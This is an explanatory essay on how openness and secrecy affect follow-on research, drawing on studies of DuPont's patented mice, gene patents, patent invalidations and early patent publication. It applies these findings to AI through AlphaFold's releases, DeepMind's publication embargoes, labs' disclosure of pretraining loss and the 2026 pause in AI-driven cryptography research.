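The chemical company DuPont enforced its terms for the use of some genetically altered laboratory mice for years before loosening them. Researchers study human diseases in such mice, and by the 1990s they had three main techniques for altering the genes. The University of Utah had a patent on "knock-out" mice, which lack a particular gene, but never enforced it. DuPont controlled the patents on the other two, onco mice and Cre-lox mice. Onco mice carry added genes that make them prone to cancer and other diseases, and Cre-lox mice let researchers switch off a gene in a single tissue. Very few universities signed DuPont's licence, which required laboratories to report their progress every year, limited the exchange of mice between them, and gave DuPont a share of the revenue from any product that came out of the research.

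Under pressure from scientists, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, reached agreements with DuPont in 1998 and 1999. These let academics get Cre-lox and Onco mice by paying a small fee and filling in a one-page form, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016). DuPont kept its patents, and access to knock-out mice did not change.

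*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) used the unaffected mice as a comparison group. Scientists who create a new strain publish a paper about it, and later users of the strain cite that paper, so citations roughly measure how much research each mouse supports. The study covered 2,171 such papers, about a tenth of them on Cre-lox or Onco mice. It used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one over the same period. For example, if citations to the newly opened mice had risen from 10 to 15 a year while citations to the others rose from 10 to 12, the estimated effect of the agreements would be three extra citations a year.

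Williams, taking the figure from an early draft, reports that citations to the newly opened mice rose by 20 to 40% relative to the others. Most of the new citations came from people and institutions that had not used that mouse before. The research also became more varied, appearing in a wider range of journals and with more keywords that were new for that mouse.

The growth in citations is harder to attribute to a general rise in interest because it came where the restrictions had been tightest. Murray and colleagues explained in a 2009 draft that, before the agreements, scientists could already get Onco mice from a non-profit supplier but risked legal trouble with DuPont if they used them for applied work. Cre-lox mice were hard to get for any purpose. After the agreements, citations to Onco mice rose in applied journals, while citations to Cre-lox mice rose in journals of basic research.

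On TopCoder, open code led contestants to try fewer approaches, whereas open access to mice led researchers to try more. The two results are compatible because the contestants were all competing on the same score, which gave them a reason to copy a good solution when they saw one, while the researchers could choose their own questions. A laboratory with an unusual idea is much more likely to try it when the mouse is nearly free.

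The 2009 draft also has a simple model of how openness could leave the first researcher better off, even though it hands some of the rewards to others. The first researcher succeeds with probability $p$ and then needs somebody suitable to continue the work, which happens with probability $A$. The second researcher also succeeds with probability $p$, and the finished product is worth $V$. Each stage costs a wage $w$, and openness lets the second researcher keep an extra amount $\psi$. The project is then worth the following to whoever starts it:

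$$\Pi_1 = pA(pV-\psi-w)-w.$$

With $p = 0.5$, $V = 100$ and $w = 5$, a project with no openness ($\psi = 0$) and a 40% chance of finding a successor is worth 4. If openness gives away 10 but raises that chance to 60%, the project is worth 5.5. If the chance rises only to 50%, the project is worth 3.75, and the first researcher would rather stay closed. So openness can strengthen the incentive to start a project when the first researcher has trouble finding a successor, but it weakens the incentive when a successor would have appeared anyway.

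Murray and colleagues found that the agreements did not reduce the creation of new Cre-lox and Onco mice. This is weak evidence that openness did not harm incentives, because the people who created new mice were mainly academics, who needed them for their own research and gained from the agreements like everybody else. The loss fell on DuPont, which probably gave up little income because so few universities had signed its licence. The test of incentives for companies like DuPont is whether one would pay to develop the next technique on the same terms. The draft by Murray and colleagues expressly leaves aside how to finance the original discovery.

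### Gene patents

A patent on a gene would seem to cause the same trouble as Celera's contracts, since others need the owner's permission to develop products from it. In 1998 the head of biotechnology at the US patent office wrote that a gene patent extends to any use of the gene, including uses the patent doesn't mention. However, Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, found that gene patents made almost no difference to later research. (This is the same Williams who studied Celera.)

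Genes that were patented attracted similar numbers of later papers and clinical trials to genes that applicants tried and failed to patent. Sampat and Williams compared 15,524 genes that appeared in at least one patent application filed from the end of November 2000. Applicants obtained a patent on 4,858 of these and failed to obtain one on the other 10,666. The two groups had also attracted similar numbers of papers and trials before 2001. Sampat and Williams looked only at genes in patent applications because companies patent genes that look promising. Scientists were already publishing more about patented genes than about other genes before anyone patented them, so patents may not explain why laboratories offer diagnostic tests for 13.6% of patented genes and only 6.2% of the rest.

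Across their various measures, Sampat and Williams could generally rule out effects of gene patents larger than 5 to 15%, which is clearly below the 20 to 30% in the Celera study. On one measure, the results rule out changes of more than 2% in papers or trials, but this figure overstates their precision. Most genes had no papers or trials in a given year, so Sampat and Williams added one to every count before taking logarithms, and a rise from one paper to two therefore counts as a rise from two to three. For diagnostic tests, they estimated a fall of 0.9 percentage points from an average of 12%, and the data are consistent with a fall of up to two points.

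They checked this with a second method. Some patent examiners are more lenient than others, and the patent office assigns applications to examiners more or less by chance, so a gene with a lenient examiner is more likely to be patented for reasons unrelated to its promise. The estimated effects on papers and trials were again small. The estimates for diagnostic tests were too imprecise to rule out a fall of 42%.

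Sampat and Williams think disclosure explains why patents and Celera's contracts had different effects. An applicant for a gene patent had to list the exact DNA sequence in a standard format, and the sequence then went into the open databases that researchers used every day, whether or not the application succeeded. Celera's ban on redistribution kept its sequences out of those databases. A scientist looking for genes related to a disease would come across a patented gene in the normal course of work, but would find one of Celera's only by accepting its terms and searching its data separately.

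The explanation is plausible, but their own comparison does not test it, because the sequences in both groups were public. The explanation relies on comparing one study with another, and the two forms of protection differed in other ways. Gene patents may have been easier to avoid than people feared. In 2001 the drug company Bristol-Myers reported that it had abandoned research on more than fifty cancer-related proteins because of conflicts with gene patents, but it said this while announcing a licence for another firm's method, which let it work on such proteins without infringing the patents. Companies may also have found it easier to agree on licences for patents. Patent holders ran only 0.1% of the clinical trials in the sample, so if the patents were as broad as the patent office believed, other firms must have been getting licences to run the rest.

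If the goal is disclosure, abolishing a form of legal protection can backfire, because companies may turn to contracts or secrecy instead. Celera applied for patents on its genes, mostly failed to get them, and then hired a lawyer to design contracts as the next best protection. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled that human genes were not patentable, arguing that such patents would "inhibit future innovation". That reasoning depends on companies putting what they cannot patent into the public domain. After a similar ruling on diagnostic methods in 2012, one law firm advised clients to consider trade secrets again.

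### Patents that courts struck down

In *Patents and Cumulative Innovation*, Galasso and Schankerman (2015) studied a much wider range of technologies, using 1,357 decisions on patent validity by the US appeals court for patent cases between 1983 and 2008. The court struck down at least part of the patent in 39% of them. An invalid patent no longer restricts anyone, but later applicants must still cite it where it is relevant, so researchers can compare citations before and after the ruling.

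Valuable patents attract more citations, and their owners also fight harder to keep them, so a simple comparison of surviving and invalid patents would be misleading. Galasso and Schankerman avoided this problem by using the court's random assignment of three judges to each case by computer. Some judges voted against patents 24% of the time and others 76%. The judges' votes in other cases can be used to calculate how likely a panel is to rule against a patent. For example, three judges who each vote against patents 30% of the time will invalidate about 22% of the patents they see as a panel, while three who each vote against them half the time will invalidate half. Since owners cannot choose their panel, a difference in later citations between patents assigned to harsh and mild panels must come from the decisions.

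They found that invalidating a patent raised citations to it by other firms by about 50% over the next five years. This estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range from about 3% to 120%, and a less efficient version of the same method suggests that citations more than tripled. But two patterns in the data support a real effect. The increase began only after two years, about when new research would be expected to appear, whereas publicity from the court case would have raised citations immediately. There was also no increase for patents more than 15 years past filing, which had few years of protection left to lose.

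The average effect of invalidation conceals large differences between fields. Invalidation had an effect in computers and communications, electronics, and medical instruments, where a product draws on many patents with many different owners, but none in drugs, chemicals or mechanical technologies. It also had an effect only when the patent's owner was a large firm, and the extra citations came from small firms. Sampat and Williams take the lack of an effect in drugs as support for their own result on genes. However, Galasso and Schankerman group biotechnology with medical instruments, where there was an effect, so the two studies agree less closely than this suggests.

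A model in the paper shows why patents might block research in some settings and help it in others. Two firms could each develop an improvement at a cost of 6, and the improvement is worth either 11 or 8. Both firms know its value, but only one can end up owning it. If both invest, each has a half chance of winning and loses money on average. Without a patent on the original technology, each firm therefore invests only some of the time, and sometimes neither does. Somebody develops the improvement about 99% of the time if it is worth 11 and 75% of the time if it is worth 8.

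With a patent, the owner licenses one firm, so the firms no longer interfere with each other. But the owner does not know what the improvement is worth. The firm will accept a fee of 2 whether the improvement's value is high or low, but a fee of 5 only if it is worth 11. A small change in the owner's expectations can therefore determine whether the patent helps or hinders development. If the chance of a valuable improvement is 30%, the owner earns more on average from the low fee, and development always goes ahead, compared with 82% of the time without the patent. If the chance is 50%, the owner earns more from the high fee, and development goes ahead only half the time, compared with 87% without the patent.

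Galasso and Schankerman warn against reading their result as a case for abolishing patents. The firms in their data had already made their inventions, expecting to keep their patents. Patents that reach an appeals court are also unusually valuable, so removing them probably frees up more research than removing ordinary ones would.

### A law that made inventors publish sooner

The American Inventors Protection Act, a US law of 1999, changed when people could read about a technology, whereas the studies of DuPont's mice and the appeals court examined changes in who could use it. Before the law, the patent office kept applications secret until it granted a patent, which took about three and a half years on average in 2000. The law required it to publish most applications 18 months after filing. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had signed a letter to the Senate warning that earlier publication would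 harm inventors and stifle new inventions.

Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, tested this with pairs of patents on the same invention, one filed in the United States and one in Europe, which already required publication at 18 months. Their 2022 working paper covers 316,563 such pairs. After the law took effect, citations to the American patents rose by 14.7% over ten years relative to their European counterparts, and the time to first citation fell by more than a quarter.

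The European twins had always been published after 18 months, so American inventors could have read the inventions there. Hegde and colleagues argue that few did, and that the estimate is, if anything, too low. The effect was larger when they used Japanese twins, which most Americans could not read. Some of the increase might come from citation habits, if applicants and examiners prefer to cite documents from their own patent office. But if people had merely switched from citing the European twins to citing the American ones, citations to the European twins would have fallen, and they did not.

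The law also seems to have reduced wasted effort. Very similar patents became less common and applicants abandoned fewer applications, as one would expect if inventors found out sooner that someone else had already made the same invention. Patents on more distantly related inventions began to overlap more, perhaps because inventors were picking up ideas from less closely related work.

Hegde and colleagues also measured firms' research spending, which the studies of genes, mice and court cases did not. The law affected firms most in fields where patents had been slow to be granted. Firms whose inventions became public about 16 months sooner than those of other firms raised their research spending by 4%. By the paper's estimate, raising the government's research tax credit from 20% to at least 26% would have about the same effect. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of twins, because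 fields with slow patents may have been growing for other reasons, but it still counts against the laureates' prediction. The law also applied to everyone, and Bostrom thought the effect of such a rule on progress could go either way.

Inventors had good reasons not to mind the law much. They could still get a patent and then claim royalties from anyone who had used the invention since publication. Those who gave up foreign patents could opt out of early publication. Earlier publication may also have helped inventors find customers. Hegde and Luo (2018), in *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas*, found that biomedical firms licensed their inventions about 10 months sooner under the new law. A published application with legal protection solves Arrow's problem of how to sell an idea, because buyers can judge the idea in advance and must still pay to use it.

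### The first inventor's decision

Most of this evidence is about the reuse effect. The studies show little about whether Celera, DuPont or a firm in the appeals court would have invested at all if it had expected less protection. This gap is the main reason the economics of openness remains inconclusive.

The gap is partly a by-product of good research design. A natural experiment works best when nobody anticipates it. DuPont developed Cre-lox without knowing that it would sign an agreement with the NIH years later, and a firm deciding whether to invest in an invention cannot know which judges will rule on its patent. This surprise ensures that the open and restricted technologies were similar to begin with, but it also means that inventors could not react in advance, so the comparison cannot measure the effect on incentives. If courts struck down patents predictably, firms would take that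 into account when deciding whether to invest.

Researchers can count the papers on a gene that Celera sequenced, but there is also no record of the companies that were never started because their would-be founders saw no way to make money. To measure the incentive effect, researchers need a change that firms expected, that affected only some of them, and that came before they decided how much to spend. The 1999 law came closest, but it left the main reward for inventing in place.

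If progress is proportional to spending, as in the earlier break-even example, and restrictions like Celera's reduce later research by 20 to 30%, then openness speeds progress as long as it reduces spending by a smaller share. There is no estimate of how much openness reduces spending. An average may not even be the right measure in a case like Celera's, since a company with nothing to sell fails to raise any money at all, rather than cutting its budget by a quarter. Even if Celera had raised nothing, the public project would have finished sequencing the human genome.

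### How far the evidence applies to AI

Some of these findings should carry over to AI. AI research is cumulative, and copying a model costs as little as copying a gene sequence. Celera's terms also resembled the licences on some AI models, which allow research but require a separate agreement for large-scale commercial use. The experience with Celera suggests that such terms can deter people even from work they formally allow, particularly if the terms are unclear. The mouse study suggests that outsiders with unusual ideas have the most to gain from easy access. In computers and communications, the field closest to AI in the study of court decisions, patents held back later work, chiefly when a large firm owned them and small firms wanted to build on them.

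The incentive effect, however, is probably stronger in AI than in any of these cases. A laboratory that developed a diagnostic test from one of Celera's genes was not competing with Celera in sequencing, and an academic who used an OncoMouse took no business from DuPont. But a company that downloads a model's weights can sell the same service as the developer the next day. The evidence therefore supports opening models to academic researchers more than it supports letting competitors sell them.

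Training costs also make it harder to compare these cases with AI. Creating a mouse strain took at least 18 months of laboratory work, and turning a genetic finding into a diagnostic test could take a few weeks or months. Many laboratories could afford either. Training a frontier model costs far more, so each person who reuses the weights avoids a larger expense, and the developer has more to recover. A published gene sequence was also complete in itself, whereas a published training method is of limited use at the frontier to anyone without the chips and data to apply it.

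AI has no obvious equivalent of the patent bargain, in which the inventor publishes and keeps the right to charge. That bargain worked for genes partly because the disclosure rules were so exact. Sampat and Williams note that patent lawyers usually have reason to reveal as little as the law allows, and cite a legal scholar who found many patents hard for engineers to understand. A rival has to use a patented gene in public if it puts the gene in a product, but it can copy a training technique inside its own data centre, where the inventor is unlikely to find out. AI developers therefore have more reason than gene companies did to rely on secrecy, which patents are supposed to discourage.

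A gene sequence is as useful after two years as on the first day, so Celera could sell early access and researchers could still use the data when it became free. An AI model, by contrast, loses much of its commercial value once a better one appears. A developer that released its weights at that point would give up little income, and researchers could still study the model, adapt it and build tools on it. However, they would be working a generation behind, and the evidence from genes that became public a year late suggests that research does not automatically make up for such a delay.

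## AlphaFold and the decline of publication at AI laboratories

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released two versions of one biological tool on very different terms. In 2021 it made the code of AlphaFold 2 and a large database of its results freely available. In 2024 it described AlphaFold 3 in a journal but did not release the code for six months. Both versions came from the same developer and served the same field, so they are easier to compare than most open and closed AI systems. However, DeepMind's commercial position had changed by 2024, when its sister company, Isomorphic Labs, was using AlphaFold 3 to design drugs.

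### Two releases by one developer

A protein is a chain of smaller units called amino acids. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Finding the shape by experiment has usually taken months or years, according to *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. It gets much of its information by comparing the chain with related ones in other species. Two positions that tend to change together during evolution probably touch in the folded protein.

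In late 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold was far more accurate than any rival at a contest for programs that predict protein structures. DeepMind published the method and the code in July 2021. A week later it opened a free database with hundreds of thousands of predicted structures, including those of almost all human proteins, and within a year the database covered more than 200 million proteins. But the licence on the trained weights ruled out commercial use until January 2022.

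For the seven months between the contest and the paper, outsiders could learn how AlphaFold 2 worked only from DeepMind's presentation. A group led by David Baker at the University of Washington used the ideas in it to build a program called RoseTTAFold, which was less accurate than AlphaFold 2 but much better than earlier programs. Baker's group published it on the same day as DeepMind's paper.

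AlphaFold 3 predicts how a protein fits together with other molecules, including DNA and the small molecules that make up most drugs. These predictions are more useful for drug design than the shape of a protein on its own, so DeepMind had more to lose by giving the model away. In January 2024 its sister company Isomorphic signed deals with the drug companies Eli Lilly and Novartis that paid $82.5 million up front and could eventually be worth almost $3 billion.

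The AlphaFold 3 paper, published in *Nature* in May 2024, described the method in detail but came without code or weights. Scientists could use the model only on a website, for non-commercial work and with a daily limit. The website offered a short list of small molecules, so they could not test new drug candidates on it. Hundreds of scientists signed a letter of protest to *Nature*, which normally expects authors to share their code. DeepMind soon promised to release the code to academics within six months, and did so in November.

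By then other groups had nearly finished building their own versions.

| Model | Developer | Released | Months after the AlphaFold 3 paper | What outsiders got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery, a startup | September 2024 | 4 | Weights, at first for non-commercial use |
| AlphaFold 3 | Google DeepMind | November 2024 | 6 | Code, and weights on request, for academic use |
| Boltz-1 | Researchers at MIT | November 2024 | 6 | Weights and training code for any use |
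| OpenFold3 (preview) | A consortium of academics and companies | October 2025 | 17 | Weights and code for any use |

The Chai-1 and Boltz-1 papers reported accuracy close to AlphaFold 3's, while the OpenFold group called its model a preview because it did not yet match AlphaFold 3 on every task. A drug company could therefore download and modify a comparable model about six months after the AlphaFold 3 paper, so withholding the code gave Isomorphic only a short lead.

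The lag was short partly because DeepMind had withheld little. Its paper explained how the model worked, and the main training data came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimental structures that laboratories have contributed to since 1971. Imitators only had to reimplement the model and train it, and training cost far less than it does for a leading language model.

Even so, several teams, including some at the Chinese companies Baidu and ByteDance, spent much of 2024 rebuilding AlphaFold 3. Openness should prevent this kind of duplicated work. The effort was not all wasted, because a team that rebuilds a model learns how to improve it. In June 2025 the Boltz group released a second version of its model that also predicts how tightly a drug candidate binds to its target, which AlphaFold 3 does not do. But the group might have released it sooner if it had started from DeepMind's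 code in May 2024.

Isomorphic has kept its later work much more secret. In February 2026 it published a technical report on a successor to AlphaFold 3, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine. The new system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult set of proteins and small molecules. The report gave test results but hardly any explanation of how the system works, and Isomorphic released neither code nor weights. Others needed four to six months to copy AlphaFold 3, but that is a poor guide to how long this lead will last, because this time they have no detailed description to follow.

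### What scientists did with AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 makes a good natural experiment because its predictions arrived suddenly and few people had expected them to be so accurate. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, combined databases that record what scientists have studied and published about each known protein. They found that laboratories determined structures at almost the same rate after July 2021 as before. The rate would have fallen if free predictions had simply replaced experiments.

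Researchers' choice of proteins changed after AlphaFold 2. Papers on proteins that had no earlier experimental structure became more common relative to papers on proteins that already had one. Biologists also used the predictions in their experiments. In the most common method of determining a structure, a researcher fires X-rays at a protein crystal and records a pattern, but the pattern alone does not reveal the structure. A good first guess supplies the missing information, and AlphaFold 2 could provide one for proteins unlike any already solved. Hill told Kellogg Insight, the magazine of Northwestern University's business school, that making one task much easier often lets people take on new ones.

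*AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* examines 245,396 experimental structures in the Protein Data Bank. The share of work on novel proteins had been falling for years, but the decline stopped after AlphaFold 2 came out. The shift was concentrated in studies that cited AlphaFold 2 and in proteins for which its predictions were most reliable, so a general change in biologists' interests probably doesn't explain it. The same trend appeared in 248,191 later papers that used structural knowledge, which paid more attention to little-studied human genes.

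A third analysis found larger effects on the tool's users. The Innovation Growth Lab (2025), a research group that studies innovation policy, examined 5 million publications, patents and protein structures. *Impact of AI on Scientific Knowledge Production*, by seongokryu, reports that the lab matched users of AlphaFold 2 with similar researchers and compared the changes in their output. The lab used three comparison groups so that users would not look productive just because they worked in a popular area: researchers working on other leading AI methods, on predicting proteins without AI, and on other advances in structural biology.

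The main result, according to Google DeepMind (2025), is that users submitted over 40% more novel structures. The gains went mostly to experienced researchers, and patenting did not clearly rise compared with established methods that do not use AI. DeepMind helped pay for the analysis, although the Innovation Growth Lab kept control of the method and the report. A bigger concern is that laboratories chose whether to use AlphaFold 2. Those that adopted it may already have been planning to work on new proteins, and matching laboratories on past output cannot fully correct for such plans.

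The 40% increase can be consistent with the flat total that Hill and Stein found, because it applies only to novel structures produced by users. If a tenth of all structures were novel and users produced half of those, a 40% rise would add only 2% to the total, which is easy to miss in a field whose output varies from year to year.

All three analyses compare a world with AlphaFold 2 to one without it, rather than an open AlphaFold 2 to a closed one, so they cannot show how much of the benefit came from openness. A biologist who needs the shape of one protein can look it up in the database without needing the code. DeepMind could have produced much of the measured effect by publishing the predictions and keeping the model private.

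Tool builders did need the code and weights. In 2021 an outside group combined AlphaFold 2 with a much faster way of searching for related proteins and put the result, ColabFold, online for anyone with a web browser. This helped the model reach people without powerful computers. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that AlphaFold 2 has more than 2 million users in 190 countries. DeepMind describes two of them, Turkish undergraduates who taught themselves structural biology from online tutorials and went on to publish 15 papers. Their story fits the evidence from DuPont's mice that easier access brings in new users, though a developer will naturally pick its best example.

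AlphaFold 2 itself depended on openness, because DeepMind trained it on structures that thousands of laboratories had deposited in the Protein Data Bank. Those laboratories received nothing from DeepMind in return. A laboratory that works out the structure of an unusual protein improves every later prediction system but cannot charge for the improvement. This is Arrow's problem again, and it is a reason for public funding of such experiments. It also makes Isomorphic's secrecy harder to accept for scientists who see the archive as a shared resource, even though the archive's rules allow commercial use.

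### Tighter rules on publishing

Google has a well-known reason to regret its openness. In 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the neural network design behind almost all of today's language models. OpenAI used it to build the GPT models and then ChatGPT, which became one of Google's most serious competitors.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, that the laboratory had made it harder to publish research. According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), DeepMind now delayed "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now". Google replied that its policies still allowed its teams to publish and to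 contribute to the wider research community.

The researchers gave competition as the main reason for the change. That explains an embargo on new methods, but not every restriction. According to Sherwood News, DeepMind also held back work that showed Google's own models doing badly and research that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Customers and regulators would learn a good deal from a paper reporting that Gemini failed a test, but a rival would learn little from it about how to build a better model. If laboratories publish only flattering results, the published record will make their models look better than they are.

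One objection came from a former DeepMind researcher, quoted in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, who felt that the company's priorities had moved away from sharing results for the public good. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) reports that the head of Iris.ai, a European startup, objected that the policy would stifle innovation. This complaint is unsurprising, since startups like Iris.ai benefit from free research, but it is also what the theory of follow-on innovation predicts.

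The faster others can find a method themselves, the less a six-month embargo slows them down. Outside groups copied AlphaFold 3 in four to six months. OpenAI first showed a reasoning system without explaining how it worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, four months later. If those cases are typical, many embargoed papers will describe something that the strongest rivals already know. Academics and small companies without the resources to rediscover it would then lose the most.

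The number of papers is a poor measure of this change. Industry's share of conference papers has fallen since its peak, but it would also fall if universities published more. An embargo delays a paper without removing it from the count. A laboratory can also keep publishing but leave out important details. For example, OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 is about a hundred pages long but does not disclose the model's size, its training data or how OpenAI trained it.

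The timing of safety reports is another sign of declining openness. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that in August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused DeepMind of breaking its safety pledges by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before publishing a safety report. Safety findings give away few trade secrets, so competition is a weak excuse for the delay. Researchers outside the large companies have noticed the trend too. *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot* (Kelkar, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Ben Recht, who wrote that machine learning "took a hard 180" into closed development once large language models took off.

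DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and his colleague John Jumper shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for AlphaFold 2. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had disbanded the AlphaFold team as part of an overhaul of its research strategy, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. A Google spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy. Bostrom expected reputation to be one of the rewards that developers still receive when they share their work openly. AlphaFold 2 brought DeepMind about as much reputation as a scientific project can, but this was evidently not enough to keep the team together once Google needed better commercial models.

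### Has progress slowed?

If secrecy slows AI down, the years since 2023 ought to show it. The best available data seem to point the other way. In November 2026 OpenAI published measurements of pretraining loss for 13 of the models it has trained since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Suppose a model gives probability $p_i$ to the $i$th piece of a text that it has not seen before. Over $N$ pieces, its loss is

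$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i.$$

Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score zero. OpenAI also calls this quantity log-perplexity, and measured it for all the models on the same sample of its own code.

METR, which evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the results. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast, after a break in February 2026. At the new rate, OpenAI makes as much progress on this measure in about seven months as it used to make in four years.

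This rules out the simplest version of the claim, that a leading laboratory will stagnate if it and its competitors stop publishing. It does not show that secrecy helped. OpenAI had already withheld the details of GPT-4 in 2023, so its models were closed for most of the slow period as well as the fast one, and secrecy alone cannot explain why progress sped up.

Computing power is a more likely explanation. Researchers usually describe the relation between loss and computing power with a formula such as

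$$L = E + aC^{-\alpha},$$

where $E$ is the part of the loss that no amount of training can remove, and $a$ and $\alpha$ are positive constants. $C$ is effective compute, meaning the number of calculations in training multiplied by how efficiently the training method uses them. If effective compute grows at a continuous rate $g$, the loss falls each year by $\alpha g (L-E)$. As $L$ approaches $E$, the same growth in compute produces smaller and smaller gains. A loss that falls seven times faster therefore needs $g$ to rise more than sevenfold.

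That is more plausible if effective compute was growing slowly before. If it had been growing by 30% a year, it would now have to grow more than sixfold a year, which is fast but possible. If it had been tripling every year, it would now have to grow about 2,400-fold a year. The break makes much more sense if OpenAI's pretraining had nearly stalled and then started improving again.

gw, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that this is what happened. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its research and its supply of chips kept growing, so when it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of ideas and unused computing power within a few months. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around that time as two years of research coming to fruition. If gw is right, the sevenfold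 figure reflects how slow OpenAI was before 2026 more than how fast the field has become.

The measure also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems correctly. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, largely because of reinforcement learning. Progress in the slow period was therefore faster than the loss indicates. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress on three of its four measures of capability had already sped up when models trained this way, known as "reasoning" models, arrived. METR researchers are still trying to explain why two capability indices show no break in 2026 to match the one in the loss, according to Techkoll's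 *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). They offer only a hypothesis, that models differ in how well they use longer answers.

The choice of test data could also matter. If the training data for newer models included more code, or code more like OpenAI's own, their loss on this sample would fall faster than their loss on ordinary text.

AI systems now do part of the research, which makes the effect of secrecy harder still to isolate. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. This does not mean that progress was eight times as fast, since much of the code may be of little value. In METR's *Notes* (2026), Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions the figure still implies that coding agents more than doubled what each researcher achieves. With a speed-up this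 large, a laboratory could lose a good deal from secrecy and still go faster than before. Secrecy may even have helped to pay for the speed-up, if it protected the income that bought the chips.

A company that keeps its research secret from outsiders can still share a lot internally. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each employ many researchers who can read one another's code and start from the company's best model. In the terms of the contest studies, each company is like a small open contest that only its staff can enter. They get most of the reuse effect, while everyone outside loses the chance to build on their work. Closed laboratories also still read what universities, Chinese developers and other open groups publish, so their speed doesn't show how fast they would move if nobody published.

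Public knowledge of how to train models continued to improve while the leading laboratories published less. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of open training recipes and public datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. By 2025, better data had cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes had cut it by a factor of 3.7. The models were tiny and the tests fairly easy, so these numbers may not hold for frontier models. But they suggest that laboratories would help others more by sharing details about their data, which developers rarely publish, than by publishing papers on model design.

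A real test would need several companies' losses on the same text, the computing power used for each model, and the dates when outsiders learned each method. OpenAI took a small step in that direction by publishing loss data. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that this would give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but he thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that concern (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). He wanted laboratories to set limits on loss and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

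Less than two weeks later, Anthropic's chief science officer published his own company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He wrote that laboratories rarely share such data and that he was "responding in kind". He had doubts about loss as the basis for a limit, partly because it ignores reinforcement learning, so a laboratory that reached the limit could put more effort into that stage. Bostrom had worried that developers who know more about each other's capabilities would race harder. In this case, one company's disclosure led a rival to disclose too, and both presented disclosure as a way to slow down together, though neither has yet slowed down because of it.

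### The dispute over cryptography research

In the cases so far, developers kept results secret to protect their income. Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private, raises a different problem, because publishing a weakness could help criminals and foreign governments attack systems already in use.

For most of 2026 the AI companies published what they found. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks, neither of which affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green welcomed this kind of public work (quoted in Willison, 2026). The world was replacing its old encryption with "post-quantum" methods, which should withstand future quantum computers, and Green thought there was no better time to find out which of the new methods were weak.

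Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) then announced in a joint statement on December 5 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that is in use. The companies had told the US government and restricted access to the findings, and they would not publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the official post-quantum standards. They also announced safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

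The statement did not mention a pause in research. A Reuters story, published by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cited two unnamed people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's code-breaking agency. According to them, Anthropic had been waiting since October and Google since November. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reported the request but said it was unclear whether all the companies had complied.

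The NSA was also considering requiring security clearances for sensitive work in this area and a first look at any important finding, according to the Reuters sources. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the government's role and said it was right for officials to decide "who sees what when". Some researchers at the companies were frustrated. Foreign cryptographers faced the possibility that the government would classify their own work and bar them from reading it.

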